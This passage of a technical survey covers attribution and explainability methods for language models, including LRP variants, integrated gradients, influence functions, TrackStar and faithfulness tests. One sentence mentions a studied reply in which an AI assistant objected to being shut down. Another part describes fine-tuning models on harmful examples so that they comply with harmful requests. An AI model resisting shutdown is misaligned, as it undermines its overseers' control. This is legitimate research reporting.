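Each neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any share that goes to constants in the model. Because of this conservation rule, the input scores add up to the output score. The calculation takes about as long as computing one gradient.

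### What changes when the output is text

A language model converts each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Combining the gradients for these numbers gives a score for the token. Integrated gradients also requires gradients at points between a baseline and the input. The point halfway between a baseline and the embedding of "bankruptcy", for example, usually doesn't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren, in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that such points don't represent text, which casts doubt on the gradients computed there.

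Choosing a baseline is also a problem. A black image is a reasonable baseline for an image classifier. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested an embedding of zeros, but *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) points out that this could lie close to the embedding of a word with a definite meaning. A loan application made of blanks isn't neutral either, and the model may respond to it oddly. If it does, completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real application and that odd response.

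A classifier's prediction of "decline" has one attribution map, but a generated reply of 200 tokens has 200, one per token. The simplest way to combine them is to add them. With integrated gradients, this gives a map for the whole reply, because the reply's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, and the integrated gradients of a sum are the sum of the integrated gradients. In this map, the choice of an incidental word such as "regrettably" can count as much as the choice of "decline".

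The alternative is to explain only the token that states the decision, for instance by explaining the score of "decline" minus the score of "approve". This is more specific, but the explanation may attribute much of that difference to tokens the model has already written, as in Nguyen's experiment. One can't simply follow the gradient back through those tokens to the prompt, because the step that picks each token has no gradient. A map that covers only the prompt misses any influence the application had through those tokens.

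All of these methods require the model's weights, so users who see only replies, or replies and token probabilities, can't run them. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods, classes every attention-based method as needing internal access. Users also can't estimate a gradient by making tiny changes to the input, because the interface accepts only whole tokens.

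### One path per word

Ordinary integrated gradients blends every word with the baseline at once, so the intermediate "sentences" may mean something quite different from the original. Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients addresses this path problem by moving only the word of interest and leaving the others intact. The word starts from the embedding of "mask", a special token that models such as BERT learn to treat as a gap.

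The tests used three small BERT-type classifiers and three collections of film reviews. One measure was the change in prediction after masking the 20% of words with the highest scores. For BERT on single sentences, the change was 0.392 with the sequential method and 0.345 with ordinary integrated gradients. The sequential method did better in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Sanyal and Ren's method, which builds its path out of real words, did worse than ordinary integrated gradients in all nine. Changing the baseline from the usual padding token to "mask" greatly improved ordinary integrated gradients, so the baseline seems to have mattered more than keeping the path close to real words.

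Completeness holds for each word separately in this method. Before rescaling, a word's score equals the model's output F(x) minus the output for the same text with that word masked. This is leave-one-out with masking instead of deletion, so word scores alone can be computed exactly with one extra run per word and no gradients. It also means that when two words provide the same evidence, both can get low scores, because masking one leaves the other in place. The evaluation also masks words, which favours the method. The gradient version is slow as well. With 50 steps per path, a 25-word sentence takes 1,250 gradient computations instead of the 50 needed for a single path, and Enguehard needed around five days on one graphics processor to explain BERT's predictions for 2,000 longer reviews.

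Models that write text often have no "mask" token. Enguehard suggests using the padding token for GPT-2, but did not test it.

### Relevance rules for attention

Relevance propagation has no baseline to choose, but its basic rule assumes fixed weights, and a language model's attention layers don't have them. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of which are lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. In the notation of Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, the result is

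Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The attention weights and the values both depend on the input, so it isn't obvious how to divide relevance between them.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduced a variant now known as CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that this leaves out how the model computes those weights. Their rule gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights, then passes the latter half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. A straightforward linear approximation of the normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside the model, would lose about 99% of the relevance, so they pass relevance through these layers unchanged.

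They compared the methods on open language models. For the first two columns of the table, they removed tokens starting with the least relevant, then repeated the test starting with the most relevant, and measured the gap between the two results. For the other two columns, they measured how often the top-scoring token lay inside the correct answer to a question about a passage. Higher is better in all four columns. Attention rollout, one of the methods, multiplies together the attention weights of successive layers.

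| Method | Film reviews, Llama 2 7B | Next word on Wikipedia, Llama 2 7B | Questions, Mixtral 8x7B | Questions, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
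| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP came first or tied for first in every column. However, the question-answering columns measure plausibility more than faithfulness, because a model can use words outside the answer to find the answer.

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested explanation methods on a task where the right explanation is known. In "the loans that the bank issued are", the verb is plural because its subject, "loans", is plural. On about 29,000 real sentences, they used each method to explain the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and counted how often the subject was among the two tokens the method scored highest. With Llama 3.2 1B, it was for 88% of sentences with AttnLRP, 69% with the version of LRP that holds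 attention weights constant, and 28% with the plain gradient, barely above the 24% expected by chance. With the small version of GPT-2, AttnLRP fell to 71%, behind constant-weight LRP at 74% and another method, ALTI-Logit, at 87%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed, so the lender can't assume that a method that works on one model family will work on another.

AttnLRP also has a theoretical flaw, which is that it can give different explanations for the same function depending on how the multiplications are grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the model computes (2 × 3) × 4, the halving rule assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the pair, so the 2 and the 3 get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each. Integrated gradients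 with a baseline of zero gives each number 8 in both cases.

You et al. then compared the methods with leave-one-out on BERT. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.52 for CP-LRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. They attribute much of AttnLRP's error to its softmax rule. That conclusion assumes leave-one-out is the right standard, which their own data give some reason to doubt. On longer reviews, where several phrases often make the same point, leave-one-out scored 3.14 on a removal test like the one above, while AttnLRP scored 6.36 and CP-LRP 6.75. Since both LRP methods outperformed leave-one-out by such a margin, they shouldn't be expected to agree with it.

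Researchers are still revising LRP's rules. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions ignore positional encodings and so violate conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) replaces handwritten rules for each architecture with a procedure that uses the record of operations software already keeps for computing gradients. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules while a model is running, to reduce false statements by models that process inputs such as images as well as text. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), replacing AttnLRP with an alternative in a model of cell biology left the ranking of genes nearly the same, with correlations of 0.95 and above, so the choice of attention rule may matter little in some models. Achtibat, Arras, You and their colleagues ran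 their comparisons on language models from 2018 to 2024, so their results don't establish which rule is best for current models.

### The dispute over attention weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues against treating attention weights as explanations, even though they add up to one and appear to show which words the model used. The paper assumes that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients and leave-one-out, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

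Jain and Wallace tested both premises mainly on recurrent networks, which read text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. On long film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For questions about news articles, the figures were 0.20 and 0.16. They then changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the model attended heavily to "waste", but they found weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the prediction the same. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved that prediction by only 0.006. This is likely because a recurrent network mixes information from the whole review into each word's position before the attention layer.

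Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the test of the second premise for three reasons. First, a trained part of the network computes the weights, so someone who overwrites them by hand, separately for each review, is no longer studying the same model. Second, another explanation can exist without making the first one wrong. The model reduces an average review of 179 tokens to one number, and many weightings will produce the same number. Third, Jain and Wallace hadn't measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs.

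Their own experiments showed that some of the original tasks were poor tests. When they gave every word equal weight, the F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention hardly mattered there. They also trained complete adversarial models that imitated the original predictions with different attention weights, though these weights differed less from the originals than the hand-altered ones had. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processed every word in isolation. On long film reviews, that network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. On one of the four tasks, distinguishing two kinds of anaemia, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals.

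This experiment shows that the original weights usually carry information about which words matter for the task. It doesn't show that the original model's prediction depended on those weights, which faithfulness requires. Wiegreffe and Pinter have the stronger argument on the second premise, and a later result gives it slight support. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train similar adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get them to attend differently. Alternative weights may therefore be easy to find only in simple classification, though a failed search can't prove that none exist for other tasks.

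Tests on language models have largely ruled out using attention weights alone in practice. Achtibat and colleagues found that attention rollout did worse than random scores on both Llama 2 tasks, and You and colleagues found correlations with leave-one-out of only 0.08 and 0.04 on BERT. Attention weights show how much of each value a layer used, but not what the value contained or what later layers did with it. They are also the same for every candidate next token, so they can't show whether a sentence about debts pushed the model towards "decline" or "approve". Gradients depend on which token is being explained, and weighting attention by them raised the Wikipedia score from −3.49 to 9.79, second only to AttnLRP.

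## Tracing an output to the training data

Input attribution scores the words of one loan application, while training data attribution scores the examples the model learned from. Training data attribution could therefore show, for instance, which past cases or web pages led to a refusal.

The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Let f be the number we want to explain, such as the log probability of "decline", and let D be the training set. The effect of example z is

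effect(z) = f(trained on D) − f(trained on D without z)

Leave-one-out on training data removes one example, retrains the model and measures how the output changes. This takes one training run per example, which is practical for a small credit model but not for a language model, so researchers try to estimate the change without retraining.

### The influence function

The influence function is the standard way to predict how a training example affects a model's output. It comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gives the derivation.

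Let θ be the model's weights and L(z, θ) its loss on example z. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the tokens of z. The goal of training is to find the weights θ* that minimize the average loss over N examples. At θ*, the gradient of the average loss is zero.

Now give z a little extra weight, ε. The minimum shifts to a point where the gradient of the new total is zero. Near θ*, the gradient of the old average is roughly H(θ − θ*), where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. So

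H(θ − θ*) + ε ∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0

θ − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying the shift in the weights by the gradient of f gives the influence of z on the output:

I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. If I(z) is positive, giving z more weight in training would raise f. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so it should change f by about −I(z)/N.

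Suppose a lender predicts what a loan will cost to administer by multiplying its size by a single number, θ. Four past loans had sizes of 1, 1, 2 and 2 (in tens of thousands of dollars) and cost 1, 3, 2 and 6 (in hundreds of dollars). If the loss is half the squared error, the best fit is θ* = 2, and the predicted cost of a new loan of size 3 is 6. To find the influence of the last loan, we need three numbers:

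- The gradient of its loss is −2 · (6 − 4) = −4.
- The Hessian is the average squared size, 2.5.
- The gradient of the new prediction, 3θ, is 3.

The influence is therefore −3 · (1/2.5) · (−4) = 4.8, so removing the loan should lower the prediction by 4.8/4 = 1.2, from 6 to 4.8. Retraining on the other three loans gives θ = 4/3 and a prediction of 4. The formula underestimates the drop by 40% because it doesn't account for the change in curvature when a loan is removed. With 100 copies of each loan, the estimated drop from removing one copy is 0.01200, and the actual drop after retraining is 0.01205.

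The formula assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there (so the Hessian has an inverse), and that removing the example changes the weights only slightly.

### Where the assumptions break down

Size is the most obvious obstacle. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and the formula also needs a gradient of 8 billion numbers for every training example.

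The assumption about the minimum fails too. Developers stop training early to save compute and avoid overfitting, and many different settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. The Hessian can then show that the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions. Researchers usually add a constant to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping. Grosse and colleagues explain that the damped formula approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model, rather than retraining it, to give z more weight while penalizing large changes to its weights and predictions. They checked their estimates against this local adjustment, and they expect influence functions to miss cases where an example causes the model to reorganize during training.

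A different problem arises when hundreds of documents state the same fact. Removing any one of them barely changes the model's output, even though the model would not know the fact without any of them. This is the same difficulty as with the bankruptcy and the missed payments, on a much larger scale. Grosse and colleagues examined eight replies in detail and found no training sequence for which one more copy would have multiplied the reply's probability by 2.7 or more, and few for which it would have raised the probability by more than about a tenth.

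A finished assistant has also gone through several stages of training. The same researchers analysed only pretrained models, so their results help explain how a model became able to produce a reply, but not why the assistant gives that reply rather than another after post-training. Outside users of a closed model can't run any of these calculations because they don't have the weights or the training data.

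### Cheaper approximations

Grosse and colleagues made the Hessian manageable with a Kronecker-factored approximation. This approximation ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the Hessian per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. If we assume that the layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, the block factors into two matrices of a million entries each, which a computer can invert separately. This method is called K-FAC, and a variant called EK-FAC adds a correction to the estimated curvature.

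"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" used EK-FAC to estimate the influence of training texts on the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters, though it covered only some of the layers and a fraction of the pretraining data. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the largest model, the top text was a story in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. However, a text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply.

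TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, made it possible to search a whole pretraining corpus. It computes the gradient of each training passage and divides every component by its typical size, so that a few large components don't dominate. A random projection, which the earlier method *TRAK* (2023) also used, then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers. A correction based on an approximate Hessian reduces the weight of whatever all the queries have in common, such as the words "is located in the following country". Finally, TrackStar scales each result to length one. The influence of a passage on a query is the dot product of their lists of numbers.

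The compressed gradients can be reused for every query. Chang and colleagues computed them for all 365 million passages in C4, a collection of web text they had used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that influence the answer

Chang and colleagues then searched C4 for the passages behind 5,415 facts. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and Gecko. BM25 is a search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Gecko is a model that compares texts by meaning. Neither uses the language model whose answer is being traced.

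A separate model judged whether the retrieved passages stated the fact. The passages' influence on the answer was measured by training the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten and averaging the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Average of 1/rank for the first passage that states the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
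|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar without the Hessian correction | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the answer more. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar found raised the answer's probability by 0.90%, while sentences labelled in advance as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

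Some of the passages TrackStar picked out make sense as indirect evidence. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which supports "Dutch". The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a professor in California also called Alemayehu. The model may have linked Shumye to Ethiopia by name alone. Other passages were plainly noise, such as an advertisement for a gaming podcast given as the source for the fact that Cadillac originated in Detroit.

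The influence test favours TrackStar, because a training step moves the weights roughly along the passage's gradient, and TrackStar chooses passages by their gradients. The test also measures how training on a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from the passage's effect during the original training. If the model learned a fact early, training it on another passage that states the fact has little effect. Conversely, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next.

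Retraining gives better evidence. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mention only one half. The first model learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts they tested. The second failed to learn 261 of these, but it still learned about 400 without the sentences most likely to state them. The filter may have missed some alternative names, and the test was multiple-choice, so general associations may sometimes have been enough to pick the right answer.

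For the 261 facts that depended on the removed text, no influence method did well at finding sentences that mention both names, which made up at most 26% of the top ten. With K-FAC, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the names. We can't tell how many of these were mistakes, because the removed text sometimes included single-name sentences, which may have helped the model learn the fact.

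### Looking for exact matches

If the training data is public, one can also search it for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data of 4.6 trillion tokens is open. The search has five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word in the training data, without crossing a sentence boundary.
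2. Keep the stretches whose tokens are jointly rarest, which favours long and unusual ones. A reply of 458 tokens keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
5. Rank the documents with BM25 by their similarity to the prompt and reply.

The system is fast because its index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows. The longest match for any part of the reply is next to where that part would fall in the list, so one look-up finds it. On 98 conversations, the search took 4.5 seconds on average. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top-ranked document at 1.82 out of 3.

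Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the reply or as evidence that it is true. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but the model might have written them without that document. The search also misses documents that taught the model the same fact in other words. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables was enough to hide the source of longer snippets.

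Exact matches also tend to fall outside the part of the reply that matters most to the lender. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the method to moral judgments by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. A decision is only a few words long, so few matched tokens could come from it. A loan decision is just as short, so the lender would learn nothing about a refusal from finding "decline" in the training data.

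### Training as a random draw

Retraining is an imperfect standard because two training runs on identical data produce different models. The starting weights and the order of the examples are both random. If the output changes after someone removes a document and retrains once, chance may be the reason.

Suppose the probability of "decline" varies between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and removing a document lowers it by 0.1 points on average. One would need 3,200 runs with the document and 3,200 without it for that difference to be twice its standard error.

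*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines a training example's influence as the difference it makes to the distribution of outputs over many training runs. That difference can be in the distribution's average, spread or whole shape. In a small curve-fitting problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A method that measures only the average would have ranked the second point too low.

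They also derived influence functions in a new way. Let rₜ be the sensitivity of the weights at training step t to the extra weight on z. If η is the size of a step, and we average over the random choice of examples, then

rₜ₊₁ ≈ rₜ − η (H rₜ + ∇L(z, θₜ))

Following this sensitivity through training is called unrolled differentiation. Once the weights have settled at a local minimum of the loss, r stops changing when H r = −∇L(z, θ), so r = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ), the same shift as before. This holds at whichever minimum a training run reaches, so we no longer need to assume that the loss has only one.

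The proof still requires training to settle in one of the valleys, which pretraining generally doesn't do. In an experiment on predicting the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. The other experiments used the curve-fitting problem and images of handwritten digits, so the evidence doesn't yet extend to language models.

### Do influence functions work on language models?

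*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they mostly don't. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of harmless examples and 20 harmful ones, which made the models comply with harmful requests. They then tested whether three influence methods could identify the harmful examples as the cause.

For Llama 2, the methods picked a harmful training example as the most influential 93% to 95% of the time when half of the examples were harmful, but only 0.1% to 7% of the time when 8% were. For a reply about insider trading, one method ranked an example about recycling paper as the most influential. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, picked a harmful example 98% of the time at both proportions.

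Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. Damping can outweigh the Hessian, which reduces the formula to a comparison of raw gradients. Fine-tuning may not reach a minimum. And a change in the weights may not reflect a change in behaviour, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights equally far. The last reason is the weakest, because total distance ignores direction, while the influence formula multiplies the shift in the weights by the gradient of f and so includes only movement in directions that affect the output.

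Later results suggest that many of the failures come from how the methods process gradients, including whether they scale them to length one. When Chang and colleagues left out only the Hessian correction, the score for finding passages that state a fact was 0.252. When they also left out the scaling, the score fell to 0.003, and long, irrelevant passages with large gradients ranked highest. The formula that Li and colleagues tested does not include this scaling.

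Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found another cause, which is that many documents can teach the same fact. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the constant output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents taught each fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

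The usual training loss for a token with probability p is −log p, and its gradient contains a factor of 1 − p. If the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the crucial token with probability 0.99, this factor shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth, and the gradients of unimportant tokens outweigh it. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks the 1 − p factor, and averaged only each document's highest-scoring tokens. The two changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

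They also tested the new loss on a benchmark of facts that a model gets right only after fine-tuning, by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. Accuracy dropped by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. This is the strongest evidence that influence methods can find documents on which a language model's answers depend, but it comes from fine-tuning, where there are far fewer documents to search than in pretraining.

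Comparing internal representations worked best for Li and colleagues but did badly throughout the tests with invented facts. Harmful requests probably resemble one another inside the model, so the method can recognize them as a type, but documents about different made-up functions also look much the same, which makes it hard to tell which one is the source of a particular fact.

The evidence for pretraining is mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues also removed sentences with particular grammatical patterns from the training data of small models, then tested whether influence methods could find such sentences in the full data. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the pattern. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, compared with 100% for BM25. Many of the top sentences without the pattern were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt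 his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which removing influential sentences with this kind of indirect relevance lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), however, cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that, outside research, someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make about whose data influenced a model.

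## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation of a model's decision is hard to check because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retraining the model without those inputs, scrambling the model's weights, or building a model whose workings they already know.

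### Deletion curves

A deletion test removes the parts of an input in order of their scores, highest first, and records the model's output after each removal. If the scores are faithful, the output should change quickly.

Suppose a classifier reads a five-sentence loan application and gives "decline" a probability of 0.9. With no sentences, it would give 0.2. The sentences about debts and missed payments each add 0.3, the one about income adds 0.1, and the ones about the applicant's address and the purpose of the loan add nothing. Method A ranks the sentences debts, missed payments, income, purpose, address. Method B ranks them purpose, debts, income, missed payments, address.

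| Sentences removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Method B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average of all 120 orders | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The score is the area under the curve, with the points joined by straight lines and the whole horizontal axis counted as 1. Lower is better. Method A scores 0.37 and method B scores 0.55. Random orders also average 0.55, so method B's ranking is no better than chance, which is hard to see from its curve alone.

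Two related measures use only one point. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the top-ranked parts, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else. For a faithful explanation, the first drop should be large and the second small. But in the earlier application, a bankruptcy and six missed payments are each enough for a refusal. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy gets a perfect sufficiency score, because that sentence alone still leads to a refusal. Its comprehensiveness score is the worst possible, because the missed payments lead to the same refusal once the sentence is removed.

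Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They compare eight measures and argue that most of the disagreement is not measurement error. An explanation that lists important sentences can mean that the model's decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, so the tester has to choose which meaning to test.

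### Deletion tests on language models

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies the deletion test to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. It replaces the prompt's sentences one after another with markers that normally end a text, and tracks the probability of the original output. That probability may fall simply because ordinary prompts don't look like this. To avoid this problem, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of changes to the input and the model has seen changes of that kind in training.

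Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the results of a faithfulness test depend on how the text is changed. They took seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, kept the top-scoring 20% of the tokens in each text, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They counted how often the chosen tokens preserved the model's answer better than an equal number of random ones. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores beat random choices 86% of the time with deletion and 43% of the time with replacement. Across 28 combinations of model and task, switching between deletion and replacement moved five across the 55% line that they treat as evidence of faithfulness.

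With deletion, attention or gradient scores did worse than random in 18 of 56 cases, although six of those were within three percentage points of 50%. Attributions that matched the words people had marked as important did no better on the test, with correlations below 0.04 for the three models Basu and Chakraborty checked. They recommend running both versions of the test and treating the gap between the results as a measure of uncertainty. This is sensible, but both versions change the input in unnatural ways, so their results can agree for the wrong reason.

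Faithfulness tests may not treat all methods the same way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that some tests remove more information when a method spreads its scores widely than when it concentrates them, and it adjusts for the difference.

When the output is generated text, testers must also decide how to measure its change. Rezaee and colleagues note that a model can still write plausible text from memory after losing the sentences it had used, so the reply may change little even when its real source is removed. The choice of measure also matters, as their comparison with LIME showed. For a loan, the safest thing to measure is still the decision itself.

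### Retraining the model or scrambling it

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around the problem of unnatural inputs. Their test removes the top-ranked features from all the data, retrains the classifier, and measures how much accuracy it loses. The new classifier has been trained on the reduced inputs, but it is a different model from the one being explained. If the lender's records contain both total debt and monthly repayments, the retrained classifier can use repayments when debt is removed. Its accuracy may hardly fall, even if the original relied entirely on debt. The test therefore measures how much information only the removed features contained, rather than how much the original model used them.

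Repeating a pretraining run to evaluate an explanation is impractical. F-Fidelity uses less compute by fine-tuning the model to handle incomplete inputs before the deletion test. Basu and Chakraborty object that this fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset and that the test then evaluates the fine-tuned model instead of the one in use.

A more basic test is whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. If it does, replacing the model's weights with random numbers should change it. Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018 and found that many methods produced identical attributions anyway, according to *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Another version of the test shuffles the training labels. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* describes a brain-scan classifier that memorized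 95% of its shuffled labels but was right about only 55% of new cases, close to chance. Its attributions should differ from those of a classifier trained on the correct labels.

A method that fails these tests does not describe the model, but passing them proves little, because scores computed from the weights by an arbitrary formula would also change when the weights changed.

Weight scrambling carries over well to a foundation model if the tester has the weights. It requires no training, and the tester can hold the original reply fixed and explain its probability under the scrambled model. The lender can't scramble a closed model, but the idea behind the test still reveals a weakness in RoPE-LIME, which computes its scores with a small stand-in model. If the closed model changes internally but gives the same reply, the scores don't change.

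### Planted causes

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built models that add up separate functions of their inputs, which let them calculate each input's true contribution. They measured error on a scale where 0 means that an explanation's scores match the true contributions perfectly and 1 means that they are unrelated. For two models of credit data from the scoring company FICO, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had errors of 0.003 and 0.001, while LIME had errors of 0.949 and 0.193. On 2,000 artificial models, all the methods became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew.

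SHAP had an advantage in this test because exact Shapley values equal the true contributions by definition when every input has its own function. The test therefore mainly measures how well SHAP approximates those values. When inputs interact, their individual contributions are less obvious.

Another test is to add a feature that does not cause the model's output. Tan and colleagues added one that tracked the output only at test time, so the model could not have learned to rely on it. LIME and SHAP still gave it credit, but this counts against the methods only if the model ignores the feature. Exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline give an ignored feature zero. A score above zero could come from a poor approximation or from filling in missing features with correlated ones, but the model might also have responded to the unfamiliar input.

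*Explainable AI needs formalization* uses a different standard, under which a method errs if it credits a variable with no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose the income in the lender's records includes one-off bonuses. A model may subtract the bonus to estimate regular income, even if the bonus alone doesn't predict repayment. A faithful explanation should credit the bonus because the model uses it. *GECOBench*, which scores explanations of BERT on sentences with controlled gender, mentions such variables as one possible reason integrated gradients fell short of its standard. Some of what it counts as error may therefore be faithful.

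Nobody can write down the true contributions inside a large pretrained model, so testers can use tasks where the cause is clear from the problem, as Arras and colleagues did with verbs and their subjects, or intervene in the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of adjusting those features directly. The sizes of the SHAP scores and the effects had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28, but their directions had no significant correlation.

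### A limit on what attribution scores can reveal

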